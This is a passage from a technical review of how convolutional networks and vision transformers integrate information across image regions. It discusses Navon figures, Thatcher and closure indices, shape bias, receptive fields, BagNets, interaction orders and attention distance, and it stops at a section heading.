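Rezvani, Shekarizeh and Sabokrou (2023), in *Global-Local Processing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and InceptionV3, on Navon's figures. They first trained the networks on 3,000 images to tell plain circles from plain squares. They then presented 4,152 large circles and squares made of small ones, and scored the answers separately against the large shape and the small ones. They also built a third network that blurs the image and then applies only two convolutional layers.

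| network | correct for the small shapes | correct for the large shape |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85.24% | 53.65% |
| InceptionV3 | 75.6% | 62.15% |
| blur and two layers | 56.42% | 86.28% |

If the two levels vary independently, a network that responded only to the small shapes would be right about the large shape half the time, and ResNet18 did only slightly better. The scores show which level determined the answer, because when the levels conflict, an answer that is correct for one is wrong for the other. ResNet18 could still have had information about the large shape, and a probe would test for that more directly.

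Rezvani and colleagues intended the third network as a way to make convolutional networks more like people, but its success shows why these figures are a poor test of integration. Enough blur merges the small shapes into a continuous outline, so a large square made of small shapes becomes an ordinary square. A network that gets the large shape right may therefore be sensitive only to coarse scale. One control is to draw each small shape with light and dark parts that cancel out when blurred, leaving uniform grey.

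Even this control doesn't rule out addition. If the figures always have the same size and position, a weighted sum can separate large circles from large squares by giving positive weights to small shapes in the corners of the square and negative weights to those along the circle. The task would require joint computation only if the answer depended on a combination of parts, such as whether the left and right halves of the large figure are of the same kind.

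### Distances instead of response times

A feedforward network performs the same number of steps for every image, so it has no response time to compare with a person's. One could use a recurrent network and count timesteps, as Linsley and colleagues did for Pathfinder. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations between brains and deep networks*, chose another substitute and restated human effects as comparisons between distances. If people easily tell two images apart, the network's internal responses to them should be far apart too. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, extended the approach to 32 networks and 15 effects. Their global-advantage index is

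GA = (d_g − d_l) / (d_g + d_l),

where d_g is the distance between the responses to two figures that differ in their large shape, and d_l is the distance for two figures that differ in their small shapes. The index runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when changes to the large shape matter more.

Jacob and colleagues found a global advantage in a network with random weights but not in the same network after training on objects. Of the 14 architectures that Rajesh and colleagues compared after training on ImageNet, only plain vision transformers came close to the human value. Two modified transformers, Swin and DeiT, did not. Swin's attention works within local windows, and DeiT learns partly by imitating a convolutional network. Rajesh and colleagues suggest that plain transformers do better because they pool information from the entire image, whereas convolutional networks build up a representation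 of it gradually.

However, the index can be positive without any integration. Suppose a figure has 12 small shapes of 20 black pixels each. Changing the large shape moves six small shapes to empty places, which alters 240 pixels. Changing the small shapes alters 12 pixels in each, or 144 in total. The Euclidean distances between the raw images are √240 ≈ 15.5 and √144 = 12, so GA is about 0.13 before any network has processed them. A network that only counted small shapes of each kind would have d_g = 0 and an index of −1. The index depends partly on how much information about position the network keeps, and many convolutional networks average over positions near their final layers. This could explain some of the difference between architectures, as well as the positive index with random weights.

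The Thatcher index has the same form:

TE = (d_u − d_i) / (d_u + d_i).

Here d_u is the distance between the responses to a normal upright face and the same face with its features flipped, and d_i is the distance for the same two pictures upside down. On raw pixels the index is zero, because rotating both pictures doesn't change the distance between them. With Euclidean distance, it is also zero for a network that adds up its responses to separate features regardless of their position. The features change from upright to inverted in the upright pair and from inverted to upright in the upside-down pair, so the distance is the same. If the index is not zero, the effect of flipping the features probably depends on the face around them, which makes this a much better test of joint computation than the global-advantage index.

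Rajesh and colleagues found the Thatcher effect in networks trained on faces, but training on objects or scenes did not produce it. A simpler explanation still has to be excluded, which is that a network trained on upright faces may respond weakly to any change in an upside-down face. Changing the colour of the eyes in both orientations would control for this, because it doesn't change the arrangement of the features.

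The main comparisons use only the layer before the classifier, so neither index identifies the layer where integration happens. Rajesh and colleagues also plotted all the effects together, layer by layer, for several networks and saw no steady progression towards the human pattern.

### Closure

Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people group visual elements, used the term closure for the tendency to see separate fragments as one complete figure. Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, measured it with three kinds of image: a complete triangle c, three aligned corners a with the middle of each side missing, and three disordered corners d, each turned so that it no longer points to the others. Their measure is

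C = s(f(a), f(c)) − s(f(d), f(c)),

where f is the network's internal response and s is the cosine of the angle between two responses. C is positive if the network responds to the aligned corners more as it does to the complete triangle. Aligned corners would normally share more pixels with the triangle than disordered ones do, so Kim and colleagues always compared them with a triangle at a different rotation.

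In an Inception network trained on ImageNet, C was positive and increased with the length of the visible edges, just as human closure strengthens when the gaps shrink. The same architecture showed no closure after training on white noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels. It showed weaker closure with random weights or after training on photographs with shuffled labels. So the convolutional design produces some closure by itself, and learning to recognise objects in natural images adds most of the rest.

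Kim and colleagues also compared layers and found closure in all of the last eleven layers of Inception. The effect was weaker in the shallower of these. It was also slightly weaker in the deepest layers than in those just before them, perhaps because a classifier can discard shape information it no longer needs. In a small network with three convolutional layers, closure appeared only in the fully connected layer that followed them, where each unit can respond to the entire image.

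These results fit the idea that closure requires input from a wide area, but they don't establish that the network processes the corners jointly. All the figures were centred in the image or within a few pixels of the centre, so each aligned corner opened towards the middle and the disordered ones did not. A unit could add up this evidence from each corner separately and respond similarly to aligned corners and complete triangles. A two-by-two experiment would test this by turning two corners independently and keeping the third aligned.

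An earlier experiment by Nicholas Baker and colleagues suggested that networks lack closure. They used four corner fragments that people see as a fat or a thin rectangle, and covered the images with random noise. Noise along the invisible edges influences people's answers, but it did not influence those of AlexNet, which had a new output unit trained to distinguish fat from thin. Kim and colleagues object that this method shows which pixels affect the answer, whereas closure may exist in the network's internal responses. Both findings could be right, since a network can represent something that a particular output doesn't use.

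### Silhouettes with one half mirrored

Baker and James Elder tested the use of arrangement more directly in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022). They took silhouettes of animals and mirrored the top half of each, then realigned it with the bottom half to keep the outline in one piece. Most local features of these "Frankenstein" silhouettes are intact, but the overall shape is wrong. In another version, the two halves did not line up. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) include these silhouettes in *MindSet*, a toolbox of psychological tests for networks. By their summary, people did much worse on both altered versions, while networks did about equally well on unaltered and Frankenstein silhouettes. Training networks to rely more on shape did not make them sensitive to the arrangement.

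The design has the structure of exclusive-or. A silhouette is a Frankenstein if exactly one half is mirrored, and intact if neither or both are, because mirroring both halves only makes the animal face the other way. If the score for the correct class is a sum of evidence from each half, the scores of the two intact silhouettes add up to the same total as those of the two Frankenstein ones. If the network also treats left-facing and right-facing animals alike, as training on horizontally flipped photographs encourages, each intact silhouette has the same score as its Frankenstein version. The networks therefore behave as expected if they add up evidence from the two halves.

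Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than equal class scores (logits), because a score can fall without changing the chosen class. Comparing the logits for all four silhouettes would show whether the scores differ. The experiment also measures only the network's output, and a probe at each layer could test for a difference that the classifier does not use.

### Shape against texture

A more widely used test sets shape against texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer, a method for repainting one picture with the surface of another, to make cue-conflict images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. If a network answers "cat", that counts as a shape decision, and "elephant" counts as a texture decision. The score, usually called shape bias, ignores all other answers:

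shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions).

Many convolutional networks classified images mostly by texture, though they also used shape to some extent. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found that networks did better on silhouettes than on glass objects, whose surfaces have confusing internal contours, but still did far worse than people. Biscione and colleagues note that more recent networks trained on much larger datasets have a more human-like shape bias, and cite a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters as an example.

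A higher shape bias doesn't necessarily mean better shape recognition. Suppose a network gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 200 unrelated answers on 1,000 cue-conflict images. Its shape bias is 200 out of 800, or 25 percent. If a change in training turns 500 of the texture answers into unrelated ones, the shape bias rises to 200 out of 300, or 67 percent, although the network recognises no more shapes than before. Reporting the number of correct shape answers as well as the ratio avoids the problem. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) proposes an absolute measure, the Configural Shape Score.

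A network can also give the correct shape answer without using the whole shape. The outline of a pointed ear may be enough to recognise a cat, and that outline fits in one small region. Baker and Elder's result supports this, since networks trained to have a shape bias still handled Frankenstein silhouettes much like whole ones.

### Newer models on the same tests

The MindSet toolbox contains images for testing 30 psychological findings. These include Thatcher faces, along with words containing upside-down letters for testing whether the Thatcher effect is specific to faces. Biscione and colleagues ran nine of the experiments on 15 networks, including vision transformers and convolutional networks pretrained on very large collections of web images. The nine did not include the Thatcher faces or the Frankenstein silhouettes. People recognise over 90 percent of the objects in the toolbox's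 line drawings, dotted outlines and texture-filled shapes, but none of the networks came close to that.

One of the nine experiments, which is especially relevant to arrangement, changes a figure made of several line segments in two ways. In the relational change, one part moves relative to its neighbour, for example from above it to below it. In the coordinate change, the part and its neighbour move together, which keeps their relation. People notice the relational change more, even though the coordinate change moves more of the figure. The networks' responses to the two changed figures were about equally similar to their responses to the original, and in some early layers the relational change had the smaller effect. A simple comparison of pixels would tend to show a larger effect for the coordinate change, so a human-like result would have been convincing evidence that the networks are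 sensitive to relations.

Large multimodal models, which process both images and text, do better on some of these tests. When GPT-4 came out, Biscione and colleagues found that it recognised silhouettes and line drawings but mistook a banana filled with repeated characters for a crescent moon or a pair of scissors. Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs later gave 22 of the 30 experiments to several multimodal models, including GPT-4o. The models did much better on dotted, textured and silhouette images, but still did worse than people on many tests of simpler visual abilities. Biscione and colleagues point out that the models may have improved on textured images because they were trained on similar pictures. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its failures are weak evidence about current ones.

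### Finding the layer

A behavioural score describes a whole network. To locate an effect in a particular layer, researchers have to apply the same comparison to internal responses throughout the network. Biscione and colleagues first report each network's result at the layer with the largest effect, then warn that choosing a layer this way is uninformative. Their test of amodal completion, the ability to represent the hidden part of a partly covered object, illustrates the problem. In one large ResNeXt, a convolutional network, the human-like difference was largest in the early layers and then disappeared. In a DeiT transformer, it was fairly consistent across layers but very small. Nearly all these differences were statistically significant because there were many images and the responses varied little. Choosing the layer on one set of images and measuring the effect on another would remove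 the selection bias, but it would not make a very small effect larger.

One design in the toolbox resembles a two-by-two contrast. Two images each contain a single dot, in different places. The experimenter then adds a second dot to both images, in the same place in each. The added dot alone doesn't distinguish the images, but people tell them apart faster with it, because the two pairs of dots differ in orientation or spacing. If a network's response were the sum of its responses to the individual dots, the added dot would shift both responses by the same vector, and the Euclidean distance between them would not change. A change in that distance shows that the network computes something from the two dots together. In an earlier study that Biscione and colleagues describe, networks were sensitive to some of these combinations only in their later layers, whereas people are thought to process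 them early.

Hojin Jang, Pawan Sinha and Xavier Boix also found a late effect in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition in neural networks* (2025). They trained networks to identify composite letter patterns either from the arrangement of the parts or from the parts themselves. Networks that learned from arrangement coped better with rotated and rescaled patterns and with new parts. When both cues were available, networks relied mainly on arrangement, and sensitivity to it emerged in later layers without any recurrence. The results extended to images of faces. Feedforward networks can learn configural processing when it helps with the task, so the networks in Baker and Elder's experiment probably ignored arrangement because ordinary object classification seldom depends on it.

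In a convolutional network, an effect may appear only in later layers because units in early layers have windows too small to cover both parts. The dots in the MindSet images, for example, are at least 20 pixels apart. Varying this distance would test the explanation. If window size is the cause, the effect should appear in earlier layers when the dots are closer together.

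## Receptive fields and patch-only classifiers in convolutional networks

The kernel sizes and strides of a convolutional network determine the earliest layer in which two distant parts of an image can affect the same unit, so that layer can be calculated before training. Experiments are needed to find out whether the trained network combines the two parts there, in a later layer, or not at all. Classifiers of photographs need to combine surprisingly little information over long distances.

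### How the receptive field grows

A layer's kernel width k is the number of neighbouring units that each unit reads along one dimension. Its stride s is the number of positions the kernel moves between one unit and the next. Let r be the width of a unit's receptive field in pixels, and j the distance in pixels between the receptive fields of neighbouring units. For the input pixels themselves, both are 1. A unit in layer ℓ reads k units from the layer below. The first of these covers r pixels and each of the others extends the range by j pixels, so

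r(ℓ) = r(ℓ−1) + (k(ℓ) − 1)·j(ℓ−1)

j(ℓ) = j(ℓ−1)·s(ℓ).

If every stride is 1, each layer adds k − 1 pixels and the receptive field grows linearly with depth. A stride of 2 doubles what every later layer adds. Here is a small network without padding, where u = 0, 1, 2, … numbers the units in a layer:

| layer | k | s | r | j | pixels that unit u covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | u to u + 2 |
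| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2u to 2u + 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 2u to 2u + 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 4 | 4u to 4u + 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 21 | 4 | 4u to 4u + 20 |

Suppose one patch occupies pixels 4 to 7 and another occupies pixels 18 to 21. A unit that depends on both must cover at least pixels 7 to 18, which is 12 pixels. The receptive fields in layer 4 are 13 pixels wide, but they start only at multiples of 4. The one covering pixels 4 to 16 misses the right patch, and the one covering pixels 8 to 20 misses the left patch. Layer 5 is therefore the first layer where a unit can combine the two patches, because its unit 1 covers pixels 4 to 24 and contains both completely. If both patches move two pixels to the left, unit 1 of layer 4 overlaps both. So the first possible layer depends on the patches' position as well as the distance between them. In a two-dimensional image, the receptive field has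 to span the distance both horizontally and vertically.

This calculation gives only an upper bound, because training may leave a pixel inside the receptive field with practically no influence.

Networks with wider receptive fields tend to classify more accurately. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), as quoted by the tutorial site AI Summer, reports that accuracy rises with the logarithm of receptive field size, so each doubling in size comes with about the same gain. The networks in such a comparison also differ in other ways, so receptive field size may not cause the whole gain.

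### The effective receptive field

Pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have much more influence than pixels at its edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence with the derivative ∂y/∂x, the change in a unit's value y per small change in a pixel x. They set the gradient to 1 at the central unit of the output layer and to 0 at all the others, then back-propagated to the image, which gives the derivative for every pixel in one pass. In networks with ReLUs, this derivative depends on the input, so they averaged over many inputs. The effective receptive field is the region where the influence is not negligible. In their experiments on network depth, they counted every pixel with more than about 4.5 percent of the centre's influence. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and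 Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses the term differently, for the whole area that could possibly affect a unit.

Influence concentrates near the centre because central pixels have more paths to the unit. In a one-dimensional network with kernels of width 3, all weights equal to 1 and no nonlinear function, the derivative for each pixel is simply the number of paths:

```
1 layer                1   1   1
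2 layers           1   2   3   2   1
3 layers       1   3   6   7   6   3   1
4 layers   1   4  10  16  19  16  10   4   1
```

After four layers, the outermost pixel has a single path to the unit, which moves inward at every step, while the central pixel has 19. With more layers the numbers approach a Gaussian bell curve, for the same reason that the total of many dice does. For n layers with kernels of width k, its standard deviation is

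√(n(k² − 1)/12).

With k = 3 and 24 layers, the standard deviation is 4 pixels and the full receptive field is 49 pixels wide. With 96 layers, the standard deviation is 8 pixels and the full field is 193 pixels wide. Quadrupling the depth makes the full field about four times as wide but only doubles the effective one. The effective field grows as √n, so its share of the full field shrinks as 1/√n.

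If the weights are random with a mean of zero, the variance of the derivatives follows the same bell curve, though ReLUs distort it somewhat. In simulations, Luo and colleagues found that the effective width grew as depth to the power 0.56, while its share of the theoretical receptive field shrank as depth to the power −0.43. These exponents are reasonably close to the predicted 0.5 and −0.5. Strides widen the effective field, as do dilated kernels, which leave gaps between the positions they read. Shortcuts between layers narrow the effective field.

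Training also widens the effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network to label the pixels of street scenes. Its top units had a receptive field 505 pixels wide, but the effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after. A second residual network took images of 32 by 32 pixels and had a receptive field 74 pixels wide, yet even after training the effective field did not fill the image. The receptive field calculated from a network's architecture can therefore be much larger than the part of the image a unit uses.

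The effective receptive field measures only mixing, and only for small changes to the input. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a and b come from separate regions, has zero derivatives when both are 0. Neither region seems to influence the unit, yet setting both a and b to 1 raises its value to 0.5. Averaging over inputs reduces this problem. But even an accurate map of influence doesn't show whether a unit adds two regions or computes something from their combination, because a sum has large derivatives too.

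### Classifying photographs from small patches

One way to find out how much a task requires combining information from separate parts of an image is to build a network that cannot combine it. Brendel and Bethge (2019) did this with BagNets in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, and replaced many of its 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, which read a single position and so don't widen the receptive field. Each top unit of the resulting network, BagNet-q, has a receptive field of only q×q pixels.

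The network computes 2,048 features for each patch of that size, and a linear classifier turns them into one score per class. The network then averages each class's scores over all patches to get the class logits. It can compute anything its layers allow within a patch but can only add scores from different patches, so the two-by-two contrast of a logit is zero for any two regions too far apart to fall within one patch.

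Each class logit is thus close to Minsky and Papert's diameter-limited perceptron, except that the detectors return graded values and have the same weights everywhere in the image. Averaging also discards position, so cutting a picture into pieces much larger than q and rearranging them changes the votes only near the seams. This makes it hard for the network to tell apart images made from the same pieces, like the pairs in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*.

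Brendel and Bethge trained three versions on ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. They report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the five highest-scoring classes.

| network | share of the image in one patch | top-5 accuracy | correlation of its logits with VGG-16's |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.16% | shown only on a graph | 0.70 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.58% | 80.5% | 0.79 |
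| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 87.6% | 0.88 |

BagNet-17 matches the accuracy of AlexNet, whose units cover far more of the image. Before deep learning, classifiers that counted local features had reached at most 75 percent. Brendel and Bethge also tested BagNet-33 by replacing every patch's score with 1 or 0, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold. With the best thresholds, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so the network can classify most photographs by counting the patches that favour each class.

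The most influential patches show how this is possible. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in these photographs tend to hold up their catch. They recognise book jackets by their text, and so confuse them with T-shirts and websites. They label a picture of a cleaver beside some cucumber "Granny Smith" because the edges of the green slices look like those of an apple.

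So most ImageNet labels don't require joint computation over regions wider than 33 pixels. This is a property of the dataset and gives little evidence about how other networks classify the images. A network with a larger receptive field might use the same local cues or reach similar accuracy in another way. The correlations with VGG-16 don't show which, because two good classifiers will give similar scores whenever both are right.

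### Do standard networks add up their evidence?

Brendel and Bethge tested this more directly by masking. They divided each image into a grid of squares and selected every second square in every second row, which covers about a quarter of the image and leaves gaps one square wide. They replaced these squares with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In an additive network, masking all of them reduces the class logit f by the sum of the separate reductions:

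f(x) − f(x with all squares masked) = Σ [f(x) − f(x with square i masked)].

With only two squares, the left side minus the right side is the negative of the two-by-two contrast. Brendel and Bethge used the correlation between the two sides as their score. By this measure, VGG-16 had few interactions between parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks had stronger interactions, so the near-additivity of VGG-16 is not a general property of convolutional networks.

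A high correlation does not establish additivity. Suppose that in three images the logit reductions from masking each part separately add up to 2, 4 and 6, while masking all the parts together reduces the logit by 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect, but the joint effect is only half the sum in every image. The average absolute difference between the joint effect and the sum would reveal this discrepancy. The VGG-16 result therefore shows that the separate effects predict the joint effect well, which is a weaker finding than additivity.

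VGG-16 also classified scrambled photographs well. Brendel and Bethge scrambled them with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which builds a new image with the same hidden-layer statistics as the original but doesn't record where each feature was. People find many of the results hard to recognise, while the accuracy of VGG-16 fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent. The test probably favours VGG-16, because the algorithm preserves statistics of the kind of features this network computes. Units in its higher layers also have large receptive fields, so matching their statistics may keep large pieces of an object intact. The algorithm works poorly with residual networks and DenseNets (convolutional networks with many more shortcut connections), so the result doesn't extend to them.

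Brendel and Bethge also masked the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels that were most predictive according to a BagNet, about 13 percent of the image, and measured the probability that other networks still assigned to their leading class. They compared this with masking squares selected with DeepLIFT, an attribution method applied to the tested network itself.

| tested network | squares chosen by BagNet-17 | squares chosen by DeepLIFT |
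|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 |

Masking the patches the BagNet chose lowered the probability more in every network, so all four depend heavily on patches that are informative on their own. The probability stayed higher in the deeper networks, which Brendel and Bethge take as a sign that these networks use larger spatial relationships. But an additive network would also keep a high probability if it had more redundant evidence or larger initial logits. The masking test on logits is therefore better evidence that deeper networks depart from additivity.

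### Interactions in different contexts

The masking test keeps most of the image visible, and two patches might interact differently when there is less around them. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, measured how interactions depend on the amount of context. They divided each image into n patches. Let v(S) be the network's output when the patches in a set S are visible and the average pixel value covers all the others. For two patches i and j and a context S that contains neither,

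Δv(i, j, S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

This is the two-by-two contrast in context S. The interaction of order m, written I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j), is the average of this contrast over all contexts of exactly m patches. There are far too many contexts to try them all, so the average is estimated from a sample. The strength J⁽ᵐ⁾ is the average absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾ over pairs and images, divided by the mean of that quantity over all orders. The network's output is taken to be the log odds of the true class, which avoids much of the distortion that probabilities introduce.

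In AlexNet, VGG-16 and several residual networks, interactions were strong when fewer than about 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the patches were visible, and weak when about half were. Deng and colleagues concluded that networks readily learn very simple and very complex interactions but have difficulty learning those in between, and called this a representation bottleneck.

The words "simple" and "complex" can be misleading here, because the order counts the other patches that are visible, not the patches that take part in the interaction. Suppose the output is a·b, where a and b are each 1 if their patch is visible and 0 otherwise. The contrast is then 1 in every context, so this two-patch interaction is equally strong at every order. If the output is instead the product of all n patches, the contrast is non-zero only when every other patch is visible, so the interaction appears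 only at order n − 2. Strong high-order interactions may therefore include simple ones that persist as more patches become visible.

Low strength at middle orders is also ambiguous, because the measure averages contrasts over contexts before taking the absolute value. Contrasts with opposite signs can therefore cancel, as they do for parity. Suppose the output is a·b·(2c − 1), where a, b and c are each 1 if a given patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The contrast of a and b is −1 when c is hidden and +1 when it is visible, so a and b interact strongly in every context. With ten patches besides a and b, c is in none of the contexts of order 0, half of those of order 5, and the only one of order 10. The average contrasts at these orders are −1, 0 and 1, so a and b appear not to interact at order 5. Averaging the absolute value of each contrast, as Li and colleagues do, would distinguish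 interactions that cancel from interactions that are absent.

Deng and colleagues explain the pattern by how networks learn. They calculate that the training signal for order m is proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m),

where C(n − 2, m) is the number of possible contexts of that size. This number is largest in the middle, where the gradients from different contexts tend to cancel. With 12 patches, the signal at orders 0, 5 and 10 is in the ratio 1 to 0.034 to 0.091. With 100 patches, the middle order would have only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the signal at order 0, far too little to match any real network. To fit the measured curves, they replaced n with a much smaller number, arguing that a network's features are redundant. The formula also treats the gradients from different contexts as uncorrelated, although many contexts share most of their patches. The calculation gives a plausible reason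 for a dip in the middle, but the close fit is weak support for it.

Networks can classify images about as accurately without the usual pattern of orders. Deng and colleagues added terms to the training objective that encouraged or penalised certain orders. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, VGG-16 reached 90.50 percent accuracy with normal training, 89.99 with high orders penalised, 90.29 with middle orders encouraged and 90.84 with low orders penalised. Compared with normally trained networks, those with low orders penalised lost more accuracy when random patches were missing than when only the edges of the image were. Deng and colleagues infer that normal networks rely more on local patterns, much as Brendel and Bethge suggest. However, the edges seldom contain the main object, so the two conditions differ in how much the missing patches matter as well as in how they are arranged.

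*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, found the same dip in five kinds of vision transformer, four language models including BERT, and networks that classify three-dimensional shapes. The dip appeared by about the tenth pass through the training data and persisted to the end. Convolution is unlikely to be the cause, since the dip appears across such a range of architectures. However, the follow-up uses the same measure and averages over contexts in the same way, so it doesn't show whether the middle-order interactions are missing or cancel out in the average. Its explanation, that effects fluctuate strongly between partial contexts, would fit cancellation well.

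### Reading a combination from the weights

All these tests treat the network as a function from images to scores, so they can't show which layer combines the parts, but the network's weights sometimes can. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that detects cars in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. The unit is in mixed4c, a layer in the later middle of the network, and takes input from units in earlier layers that detect car windows and wheels. Its weights for each of these inputs form a small grid, with one weight per position in the kernel. The weights are positive at the top of the grid for windows and at the bottom for wheels. A car the right way up therefore excites the unit more than the same parts with the wheels above the windows, which shows that the network combines these parts in mixed4c.

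Even here, position-dependent weights are not enough for joint computation. As with the two hidden units in the exclusive-or example, the same weights can either add up the evidence from windows and wheels or produce a response only to both together. The constant determines which happens, and a picture of the weights doesn't show it. One could test which is closer to the truth by measuring the unit's response to windows alone, wheels alone, both, and neither.

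Another circuit in InceptionV1 gives clearer evidence that arrangement matters. Olah and colleagues found separate pathways for dog heads facing left and facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and later units respond to heads facing either way. Some units in these pathways detect a head together with a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side. They note that the network could instead have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, which is roughly what a BagNet does on a larger scale. Such circuits are compatible with the BagNet results, since a network may learn detectors for whole heads or cars even if small patches would be enough to label most images.

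It is uncertain how far the car detector generalises to other networks. Olah and colleagues call their evidence that different networks learn the same features anecdotal. They found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, but they don't report the car circuit in a second network. The weights they display also only approximate what the network computes, because they combine two successive convolutions and leave out the ReLU between them. *Curve Circuits* (2021) provides a stronger test for curves, using an artificial network with weights set by hand to implement the algorithm inferred from InceptionV1. Its curve detectors responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. A similar reconstruction of the car detector would show whether windows above and wheels below are enough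 to explain its responses.

In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mostly respond to other things, especially dogs, instead of keeping a dedicated car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that the network can save units this way because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same image. A researcher who looked only at single units in that layer could easily miss that the network had already combined the parts of the car.

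Methods that examine groups of units can partly overcome this limitation. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each channel (a set of units with the same weights at different positions) in ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the top class, then searched for groups of channels that tend to contribute together. These groups matched object classes better than groups based on the channels' activity, particularly in the middle layers. Removing 2 percent of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely related to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy for that class and left other classes largely unaffected. This shows that the network uses these channels together, but the method adds up each channel's contributions over the whole image before it looks for groups.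 A group could therefore reflect a spider's legs and body in the right arrangement, or the same parts scattered anywhere.

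## Attention range and global tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer's architecture, unlike a convolutional network's, doesn't help show where information is combined, because every token can attend to every other from the first layer. Researchers have to measure what the trained network does, and two well-known studies appear to disagree. One found attention heads in the lowest layers that span the image. The other concluded that the class token gathers information about the whole image mostly in the last layer.

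### Mean attention distance

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the range of each attention head by its attention distance, which is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by the attention. If Aᵢⱼ is the weight that patch i gives to patch j, pᵢ is the position of patch i in pixels and N is the number of patches, then

d = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖.

They averaged this over 128 images, each 224 pixels wide. As a small example, take four patches in a row, each 16 pixels wide, and four possible heads:

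| where each patch attends | weights for the first patch | d (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| only to itself | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| to one adjacent patch | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| half to itself, half to a patch two places away | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 16 |
| equally to all four | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 20 |

Two of these heads have the same attention distance, although one connects only neighbours and the other skips them. A large attention distance also doesn't mean that a head links particular distant regions. On the 14-by-14 grid of patches in a full image, a head that attends equally to every patch has an attention distance of about 116 pixels, but it only returns an average over the image.

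Dosovitskiy and colleagues compare attention distance to the size of a receptive field. The comparison is loose because attention distance describes a single layer, whereas a receptive field accumulates over all the layers below.

### Narrow and wide heads

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers attended to most of the image, while others attended only to a small area around each patch. Attention distance increased with depth, and most heads in the second half of the network attended widely. Heads with narrow attention were less common in hybrid models, which process the image with a ResNet before the transformer. This suggests that these heads perform some of the same functions as early convolutional layers.

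In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) confirmed the pattern on 5,000 images, using models trained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of about 300 million images. The two lowest layers had both narrow and wide heads, and the two highest had only wide ones. But when they trained two large models on the much smaller ImageNet, the lowest layers did not develop narrow heads, and the models were much less accurate. A smaller model learned narrow heads from ImageNet alone and performed about as well as it did when trained on JFT-300M.

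Wide attention in the first layer is weak evidence that a network has learned to combine information from distant regions. A head with small random weights attends almost equally to every patch, so its attention is wide before any training. The large models apparently needed more data to learn narrow attention.

Raghu and colleagues also tested whether wide heads compute something that a ResNet's early layers do not. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of internal responses by measuring how similar the responses to every pair of images are within each set, then taking the cosine similarity between the two sets of measurements. The narrowest heads in the transformer's first layer were the most similar to the ResNet's lower layers, and similarity fell steadily as attention distance increased. The wide heads therefore produce different features, but CKA can't show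 whether those features add up information from distant regions or compute something from it jointly.

### Patch tokens stay tied to their patches

Attention distance doesn't account for earlier layers, so Raghu and colleagues also measured the effective receptive field of the token at the centre of the image, averaged over 32 images. The ResNet's receptive fields were highly local and grew gradually. The transformer's were larger even in the lower layers and became much more global about halfway through the network.

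Even so, the central token still depended strongly on its own patch because of the residual stream. When Raghu and colleagues measured the output of the later attention sublayers before it was added to the residual stream, the central patch no longer dominated. These sublayers collect information from the entire image, but they add it to a vector that already contains a lot of information about one patch. In the last layer, tokens away from the edges of the image were still more similar by CKA to the input patch at their own position than to other patches.

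So halfway through the network, mixing is extensive, and yet each patch token still mostly represents its own region.

### When the class token collects its information

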